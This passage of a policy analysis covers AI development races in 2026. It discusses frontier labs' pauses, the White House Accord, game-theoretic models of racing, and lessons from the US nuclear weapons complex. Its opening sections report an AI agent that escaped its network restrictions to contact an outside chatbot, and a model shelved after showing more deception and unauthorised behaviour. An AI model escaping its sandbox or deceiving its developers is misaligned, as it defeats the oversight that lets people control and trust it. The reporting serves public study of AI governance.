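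The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. This was a great improvement on July, when OpenAI learned of an attack from a victim. OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it decided not to restart the training run involved. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though OpenAI only announced on 23 October that training had resumed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had barred internet access from frontier training.

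During this pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model had also shown more deception. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

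SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so it could have indirectly influenced this decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test that OpenAI's framework required it to pass, the law helped hold it back. OpenAI publicly cited only its own standards.

OpenAI has since made its internal procedure stricter. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI described a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures cover the research stage, which SB 53 regulates only lightly, but OpenAI can change them.

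### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The delay did not follow an incident at Anthropic. The company has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

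Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, it gives up almost half the lead. But the delay may affect the world much less than it affects Anthropic's position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

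Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. Even a developer that accepts a real competitive disadvantage may therefore gain very little time by acting alone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

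In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

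OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. They must also disclose conflicts of interest.

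Evaluators with this kind of access can notice problems that no law requires a company to report, such as a monitoring team too small for the number of agents it watches. They can also publish their findings, which INPO's nuclear plant inspectors do not do. But INPO can turn to an insurer and a regulator if a company ignores its advice. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rely on the company's fear of embarrassment, and no law requires either company to keep them.

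### The "race to the top" and its slowest runners

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because they want the same employees, customers and good press. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

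He admits to a tension in the strategy, because taking the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore needs capable models to spread its safety practices, but building them adds to the pressure that makes such practices hard to keep.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, replies that a race to the top must go together with "lifting up the floor". He accepts that companies quickly fix faults that annoy customers. But they are under less pressure to fix dangers that customers don't notice, and a safe industry needs every relevant developer to be careful enough, including the one that cares least. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, a long time in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart.

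Embedded evaluators are probably the best recent example in support of Amodei's view, since OpenAI adopted them a month after Anthropic. But the White House had by then endorsed similar arrangements for the whole industry, which may also explain OpenAI's decision. The framework revisions are evidence against his view. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival was less careful, and Anthropic gave up a promise partly because rivals would not match it.

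The disagreement with Adler has narrowed. Amodei now proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. OpenAI also wants common limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of capability thresholds. A developer could cross each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

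### Why the companies slowed down

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's two pauses. The first came four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the second began on the day of another escape. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after the escapes it found, according to Beijing Business Today. Staffing evidence like this could reveal substitution, and in this case the engineers moved towards safety.

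Public alarm and the prospect of regulation are harder to separate from the incidents, because all three grew together. On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's second pause, Governor Newsom ordered work on stricter rules. At the end of that month, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). One day before AI executives met President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A company in that position has good reasons to look careful, but that would not explain why the model did badly in tests.

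OpenAI may also have given up less than usual in its second pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was so short of computing power in early September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Computers that were not training models might have served customers instead, though OpenAI has not said that they did. The article also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival developers.

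Expected regulation is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's delay, since Amodei denies that any incident prompted it and describes the company's voluntary steps as a first move towards the law he proposes. Showing that a rule is workable can help get it passed, and a company that already follows the rule has less to lose when it applies to everyone. But Amodei says the next model needed better security and alignment, and that may be the true reason.

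Competition therefore explains the cuts of 2025 better than regulation does, and there is still no good evidence that SB 53 caused developers to cut anything. But SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers already did, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a stricter law. A stricter law could take up enough staff and computing power that developers do less of their other safety work.

The public record is also uneven. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer that never reviewed its old test runs would have had fewer escapes to disclose than Anthropic did. Judging companies by the incidents they publish would therefore favor developers that don't check for them.

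## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: audited safety, no limit on speed

When OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in late 2026, nothing obliged their rivals to wait. The leading American developers share one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. It covers how companies check their models but sets no limit on how fast they build new ones, so a company can keep every promise in the accord and still try to beat its rivals by building faster.

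### What the six companies promised

President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. On the same day, he ordered the federal government to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The document is one page long, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits.

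1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses whether the controls work.
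4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and leaves legislation for later, stating only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

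The accord goes further than California's SB 53 by providing for outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are operating as the company intends, so a developer with modest controls that work could pass, as it could under the Illinois law. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results.

The administration has since set up a task force on AI, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force first met officially on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity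 and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The pace of development is not listed separately. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in that autumn look much like the accord's third layer.

### Why a developer keeps racing when everyone is in danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to estimate what the accord can achieve without limiting the speed of AI development. The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

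Three developers have equal computing power, which doubles every six months. In the baseline, each uses 45 percent of it to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months. Better models speed up research, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

A catastrophe can happen at any time during the takeoff. Part of the danger comes from using a powerful model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year of it at the baseline level cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Going slowly keeps the world at each dangerous stage for longer, but it also means developers know more when they get there. With Gan's baseline numbers, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the harm from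 longer exposure.

A catastrophe at one developer destroys the future profits of all three. If the takeoff ends safely, each still has a valuable business, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. If all three arrive together, each has a one-third chance of winning the prize. A developer that arrives one year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance.

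Suppose all three developers are racing and agree to take one month longer. Their chance of getting through the takeoff safely rises from 25 percent to about 27 percent, a relative increase of about 8.25 percent. If only one developer delays, it makes only its own models safer, so the relative increase is a third as large, about 2.75 percent. That developer also loses 0.25 percent of its expected profits from waiting the extra month, and another 2.5 percent because its rivals are now more likely to win the prize. These losses cancel out the gain, so the developer has no reason to slow down. Its delay would help each rival as much as itself, but it does not count that benefit.

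In symbols, a developer has no reason to change its speed when

V / N = r + κπ(N − 1) / N

V is the reduction in danger when every developer takes one month longer, and N is the number of developers. r is the monthly cost of waiting, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three developers, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.75 percent, so V is 8.25 percent.

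A common rule on speed slows everyone equally, so nobody falls behind. The industry then compares the whole 8.25 percent with the 0.25 percent lost by waiting, and it gains from slowing down until another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
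| Common rule on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race, with a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three race, with a head start twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

After 69 months of doubling, each developer has nearly 2,900 times its original computing power, so even a research share of 0.06 percent exceeds everything it had at the start. The version with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine as a law, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe close to one half.

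### What the accord does in the model

The accord doesn't say how much safety research a company must do. Gan models the accord's possible effect by raising every developer's safety share, then letting each choose its research share again.

| Safety share | Research share in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
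| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The accord could therefore save a great many lives in the model, since raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe by 21 points. But developers respond by racing faster, because each month of delay now prevents less harm while the prize is as attractive as before. Gan's equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if research had stayed at 50 percent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction that would otherwise have occurred.

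The result is similar if safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful. When each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent if developers keep their old speed. But they raise their research share to 61 percent, and the risk ends up at 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. This is risk compensation, though far from the complete offset that Peltzman claimed for car safety rules.

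In the two-developer example at the start, compulsory safety slowed the race because it took resources away from speed. Here the developers take the extra computing power for both safety and speed from the share that served customers. At a safety share of 25 percent, they devote the other 75 percent to research and serve no customers. They can do this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoff. A real developer needs that revenue to pay for its computers, so it would probably speed up less. If it kept 45 percent of its computing power for customers and used 25 percent for safety, only 30 percent would be left for research, and the safety requirement would slow it down.

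Voluntary restraint by one company helps much less than a common rule. If one developer drops to the 0.06 percent share, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. The rivals slow a little because they now have only each other to beat, so their odds are already good and a further head start adds less. A milder limit of 10 percent leaves the risk at 68 percent if one developer adopts it and 52 percent if all do. These figures fit the forecast that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

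### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a hypothetical scenario worked out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not a forecast. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of a head start that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the competition for the prize would have to be for companies to race this hard, but it can't show that they do.

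Small changes in that strength have large effects. Making a head start half as decisive cuts the research share from 50 to 8 percent, while making it twice as decisive raises it to the maximum of 95 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to an AI company, so the model predicts the direction of these effects much more reliably than their size.

Gan also tries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule, which reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, but the difference shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Competition for the prize explains 44 percent of the difference, down from 65 percent. These figures average the results of removing the prize before and after making each developer count all the danger it adds. At the lower risk, making each developer count that danger would slow research more than removing the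 prize would.

The baseline calibration fails if the risk is below about 12 percent, because impatience for profits would push developers past the 50 percent research share even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are below that threshold, at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, which is well within the range of forecasts he cites. If a head start is worth as much as before, developers race even faster in such a short takeoff.

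A more important limit for judging the accord is that developers in the model cannot choose how much safety research to do. They can respond to a safety requirement only by changing speed, so the model can't show whether they would cut unaudited safety work to free resources for the audited kind. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. An outside evaluator who finds a badly isolated test environment might prevent an escape using almost no computing power, and the benefit would not appear in Gan's tables.

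### When two rivals might hold back without a rule

Each developer in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, but real companies can watch each other and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, and these firms can sometimes restrain each other without a law.

In one arrangement, both firms advance at the pace of safety research, which keeps them out of danger. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up. A firm that breaks the arrangement therefore gets a short lead, then faces a more dangerous race with most of its advantage gone.

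Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 6 percent if they kept to the pace of safety research. If racing also carries a constant yearly risk of disaster above 4 percent, the difference between the two growth rates, both firms do better by holding back. When the risk is low, they race. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, only restraint can last. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, so restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to the public.

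This conflicts with Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The difference comes mostly from whether rivals can react. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and both know exactly how far technology can safely go, which real developers do not. But their model indicates that a voluntary agreement would work only if each company could see what the others were building.

In another version, a firm can hide its newest technology from its rival for a fixed time before using it commercially. A longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies already use models internally before releasing them, and California keeps its summaries of internal risks confidential. The accord's auditors could see such models, but a rival would learn about them only if somebody published the findings. An accord that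 required companies to disclose their internal capabilities promptly might therefore do more to slow the race than one with stricter but confidential audits.

### What a common rule on speed would need

A common rule would have to bind every developer with a realistic chance of winning, including foreign ones, which Gan's model leaves out. It would also have to define speed in a measurable way. Gan's rule limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research, but the same chips serve customers and run safety research. A company might classify a training run as safety work because it makes a model more reliable, even if it also makes the model more capable. Limiting the share rather than the amount would also favour the company with the most chips. Some critics already fear that government limits on AI development would mainly protect established firms.

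The penalty for cheating would have to be large. In Gan's model, a developer that secretly speeds up by a month while the other two keep to the common pace gains about 2.7 percent of its expected future profits. For a company that expects those profits to be worth $1 trillion, the gain is about $27 billion, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Inspectors would also need to detect a breach quickly, because a company that has already won the race may not mind paying the penalty.

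Someone would also have to choose the pace. The best pace in Gan's model maximises the developers' joint profits. That measure excludes deaths and other harm to the public, which would justify going slower, and the benefits people would get from having better AI sooner, which would justify going faster.

Gan finds one other way to end the race, which is for every developer to publish its capability research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's work would add to a danger that it faced in full. In practice, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use the rest. The model also covers only the danger that AI escapes human control, so it leaves out the danger that people misuse the published research.

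If the companies agreed on a common pace themselves, they could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A law firm that Gan cites says the accord's regular meetings may already raise antitrust concerns. Under a US law on joint research, the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and the writing of industry standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to limit research could be harder to defend than one on safety tests, because it would delay better products for customers. Gan thinks limits on the pace of research could reasonably be treated differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless. The companies would probably need clear government permission before agreeing on a pace. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by setting the limit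 itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with competitors.

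## The US nuclear weapons complex: one state project without a domestic rival

A single project with no domestic competitors would not need a common rule on speed, which is one attraction of proposals for a national or international AI project. The US has made nuclear weapons through roughly this kind of project since the Second World War. No American company could gain by building a bomb before its rivals, but the government set production targets and the Soviet Union was also building bombs.

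The wartime Manhattan Project built the complex's first plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took them over in 1947, and the Department of Energy (DOE) has been in charge since 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study for Congress, describes a network across 13 states that had produced tens of thousands of warheads and contaminated the environment at most, if not all, of its sites.

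### An agency that regulated its own plants

The government owned the weapons plants and hired companies to run them. The same agency set the production goals, paid the companies and checked whether they worked safely, so shutting down a plant to fix a leak made the agency miss its own target. In 1975 Congress gave civilian nuclear power a separate regulator but did not give the weapons plants one. The Department of Energy was the only federal agency exempt from regulation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, according to High Country News.

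The Department of Energy (DOE) still generally regulates its own radioactive waste under a 1954 law, according to *Nuclear Waste* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Warheads, output and secrecy

The project took the risk of accidental nuclear explosions seriously. From 1968, designers had to keep the chance of such an explosion below one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

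That record is good, but it can't confirm the one-in-a-million standard. If every accident had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, 32 in a row without one would still happen about half the time. The record also reflects some luck. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in crashed bombs scattered plutonium.

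The US stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Secrecy kept information from Americans more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Spies gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, while people living near the Hanford plant in Washington State did not get records of the radioactive iodine it had released in the 1940s until 1986.

The US nuclear weapons complex most likely took more care with warheads than with waste because an accidental explosion could have killed the military's own people and turned the public against the whole programme. Leaking waste, by contrast, harmed people who had no say in the project and often didn't know about the leak.

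### What Hanford left in the ground

Hanford made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and kept producing it until the late 1980s. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a highly radioactive liquid, which Hanford stored in underground tanks. DOE believes the tanks have leaked about a million gallons. Operators also released an estimated 450 billion gallons of other liquids, some radioactive, into the soil.

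About 54 million gallons of waste were still in the tanks in November 2026, according to GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?* The same article cites DOE's latest estimate that cleaning up the remaining 15 sites nationwide could take another 75 years and cost a further $641 billion to $840 billion.

Hanford accounts for well over half of this. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* puts the cost of finishing the work there at $364 billion to $589 billion, with active cleanup lasting until 2086. Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, reports that DOE had already spent $65 billion at the site, so DOE expects to spend another six to nine times that amount.

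DOE's accounts show a smaller liability. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) lists $538.6 billion at the end of September 2025, excluding cleanup costs where no feasible method exists yet. Even that total is uncertain. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit* reports that outside auditors approved DOE's accounts except for the cleanup liabilities at Hanford and three other locations.

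Workers are still arguing with DOE over whether their jobs made them ill. In 2018 Washington State passed a law requiring officials to presume that work at Hanford had caused certain cancers and respiratory diseases. Giordano and Block (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick*, found that DOE had not recommended approving any of the 102 new claims filed since 2023, and that it had spent nearly $12 million fighting claims since the law passed.

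### Bonuses at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver's suburbs, made the plutonium "triggers" that set off hydrogen bombs. Rockwell International ran it from 1975 to 1989. The Department of Energy (DOE) reimbursed Rockwell's costs and, from 1979, also paid a bonus based on how its officials rated the company's work. Buffer (2003) notes in *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"*, a history for DOE, that contractors at the plant were safe from most financial risks.

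GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989) lists the scores that DOE gave Rockwell, out of 100.

| Period | Overall | Safety and health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of fiscal 1987 | 91.3 | 87 | 94 |
| Second half of fiscal 1987 | 92.1 | 87 | 87 |
| First half of fiscal 1988 | 90.8 | 80 | 94 |
| Second half of fiscal 1988 | 91.3 | 81 | Included in safety and health |

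Rockwell received about 80 percent of the maximum bonus in both years. Environment, safety and health together made up 20 to 30 percent of the overall score. A fall in the safety score from 87 to 80 would therefore have lowered Rockwell's overall score by at most about two points, and the company could have made up the loss by scoring three points higher on everything else.

The low weight was only part of the problem. DOE also gave Rockwell's environmental work a score of 94, or "excellent," in early fiscal 1988, little more than a year before federal agents raided the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. With scores that high, even a much larger weight would have rewarded the company. GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats* (1989) found that DOE had played down safety and environmental problems and paid Rockwell $26.8 million in bonuses over three years.

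DOE also had little independent information. A federal grand jury, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), later investigated the Rocky Flats plant for two and a half years. It reported that in late 1985 only two of about 55 DOE employees there worked on environment and safety, both part-time. Rockwell drafted letters to regulators and reporters for DOE officials to sign. When Rockwell asked for money to comply with environmental law, regional DOE managers told it to obey the law but did not budget enough.

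No court has tested the allegations in the grand jury's report, and at least one seems to be wrong. The report says that DOE left environmental compliance out of the criteria for bonuses, but GAO's figures include a separate environmental score for three of the four periods.

### How DOE kept inspectors out

A federal law on hazardous waste took effect in November 1980. According to the grand jury, DOE claimed in 1983 that Rocky Flats was completely exempt. A year later it claimed an exemption for waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, which covered much of what the plant produced. It conceded in 1986 that the law applied to some of this mixed waste, but disputed the rest until a judge ruled against it in 1990.

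DOE turned down nearly every request by the EPA and Colorado's health department to inspect the plant, citing national security or lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 DOE applied for a permit to burn waste in a new incinerator, then refused to let the EPA see it. The EPA had little leverage because it could not penalize another federal agency.

On 6 June 1989 about 70 agents from the FBI and the EPA searched the Rocky Flats plant. Young (2026) recounts in *Fifty for 150* that an FBI agent had got in by offering to brief the staff on ecoterrorism. Plutonium operations stopped that November, and the plant never made weapons parts again.

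Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine, less than its bonuses for fiscal 1986 to 1988. The grand jurors had wanted to indict individuals, but prosecutors did not charge any. Prosecutors also told the grand jury that, because of a 1976 Supreme Court decision, dumping radioactive material in rivers was not a crime under the Clean Water Act, so some of the worst conduct the jurors heard about may have been legal.

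Even cutting the bonus was difficult. *The Boeing Company v. The United States* (Lettow, 2007) records that a DOE official had settled on a bonus of $5.2 million for the six months to March 1989. After the raid, headquarters reduced it to $2.7 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Award Fee Determination Must Be Made By Designated Official* (2007), the court found that DOE had broken the contract, because only the official named in it could set the bonus.

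About 15,000 property owners near the Rocky Flats plant sued Rockwell and its predecessor, Dow Chemical, over plutonium contamination. The two sides agreed to settle after 26 years, according to Courthouse News' *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*.

### Outside law and a safety board

After the raid, DOE required environment, safety and health to make up at least 51 percent of contractors' scores. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) says that headquarters also began to review each bonus and DOE could withhold bonuses for unsatisfactory safety work. But officials could still raise low scores. In 1991 a DOE panel gave Rockwell's successor, EG&G, a score of 76 for three months' work, which was too low for any bonus. Managers raised the score to 86, and EG&G received $1.7 million.

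Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to review safety at the weapons plants. The board can inspect a plant and publish recommendations that the energy secretary has to respond to, but it can't fine the Department of Energy or order a shutdown. In 1992 Congress allowed states and the EPA to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste law.

These changes helped make cleanup a legal duty with deadlines. GAO put the cost of cleaning up Rocky Flats from 1995 at about $10 billion in 2005 dollars. It is less clear whether outside law would have made DOE run its plants safely at full production, because the Cold War ended about the same time and demand for new warheads collapsed.

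Outside regulation also created problems. Much of DOE's waste is both radioactive and hazardous. DOE regulates the radioactive part, while states and the EPA regulate the hazardous part. Washington State and DOE disagree about which rules apply to Hanford's tanks. GAO thinks the disagreement has slowed the cleanup and may be costing billions of dollars, since disposal sites in Utah and Texas can accept physically similar waste without such expensive treatment.

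### Violations at public and private facilities

Hanford and Rocky Flats are famous because they went badly, so they can't show whether governments are generally worse at following safety rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same job. They used air pollution records from 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011, and drinking water records from 4,277 large utilities between 2010 and 2013. They controlled for differences such as size, earlier violations, local poverty and the state each facility was in.

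| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Unsafe or improperly treated water | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failure to test water or report results | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
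| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private company can often pass the cost of a rule on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to provide the money. A regulator that fines a public agency takes money from the public it serves, and it can't credibly threaten to close the agency. Their example is the EPA, which could hardly shut down the US Navy.

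The differences are modest, with both air results at about one percentage point. The higher violation rate was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter. Most of the public facilities were local, and only 15 of the power plants were federal. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that motives other than money may make some facility managers respond more strongly to regulators.

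The weapons plants don't fit neatly into either group, since private companies ran them for the government. They also had much more secrecy and political protection than a town's water utility. So although the study supports the idea that regulators are gentler with public bodies, it can't explain contamination on the scale of Hanford's.

### How much the Cold War explains

Much of the neglect was normal for its time. Private factories also buried toxic waste, and Congress did not pass strong laws against it until the 1970s and 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment found that many problems at weapons plants resembled those at ordinary industrial sites, although the radioactive waste had no equivalent elsewhere.

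Fear of losing a war is also a serious reason to accept risk. In 1944 nobody at Hanford could rule out that Germany was close to a bomb, and storing waste in temporary tanks was defensible. The Soviet Union, also in a hurry, was even more careless. Its plutonium plant at Mayak poured highly radioactive waste into a river from 1949 to 1951, and a waste tank exploded there in 1957. But the Soviet plants also regulated themselves in secret, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the race from the effect of having no outside inspector.

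The 1980s offer a better test, because private companies then had to follow the hazardous waste law while DOE was still disputing whether the law applied to it. The arms race continued, but it did not require most of what DOE did at Rocky Flats. Letting an EPA inspector with a security clearance look at an incinerator would not have delayed any warheads. Paying for proper waste storage might have delayed some, if the money had come out of the production budget. By then the US had tens of thousands of warheads, so a short delay would have made little difference to its security.

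## A single frontier AI project: what would change and what would remain

The agency that ran the American weapons plants had no domestic rival, but it set its own production targets and checked its own safety. Recent proposals for a single AI project would also end domestic competition, and some would add checks that the weapons plants lacked.

### Three designs for a joint project

One of the most detailed proposals is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a treaty organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The US would found it with eight allies. It would hire one or more existing companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than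 people. Nobody else in the member countries could train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations unless the organisation approved it and checked that the model would not be able to automate much AI research.

MacAskill wants this near-monopoly partly so that the project can slow down. He thinks even being able to stop work for a few months now and then might be very valuable. But to get far enough ahead of everyone else, the project would fund training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, which he accepts would bring AGI sooner.

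The project would follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that link a model's safeguards to its abilities. Approving this policy or deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes. The US would hold 52 percent, so it could settle most other questions alone. The draft treaty does not list the start of a new training run among the major decisions. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres with a kill switch, intended mainly to stop the US from seizing them. The draft names no safety inspector from outside the project.

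In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether it would be a good idea. Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at four points in each model's development: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Work could continue only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts agreed, and an act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Any staff member could stop a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses, because it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them.

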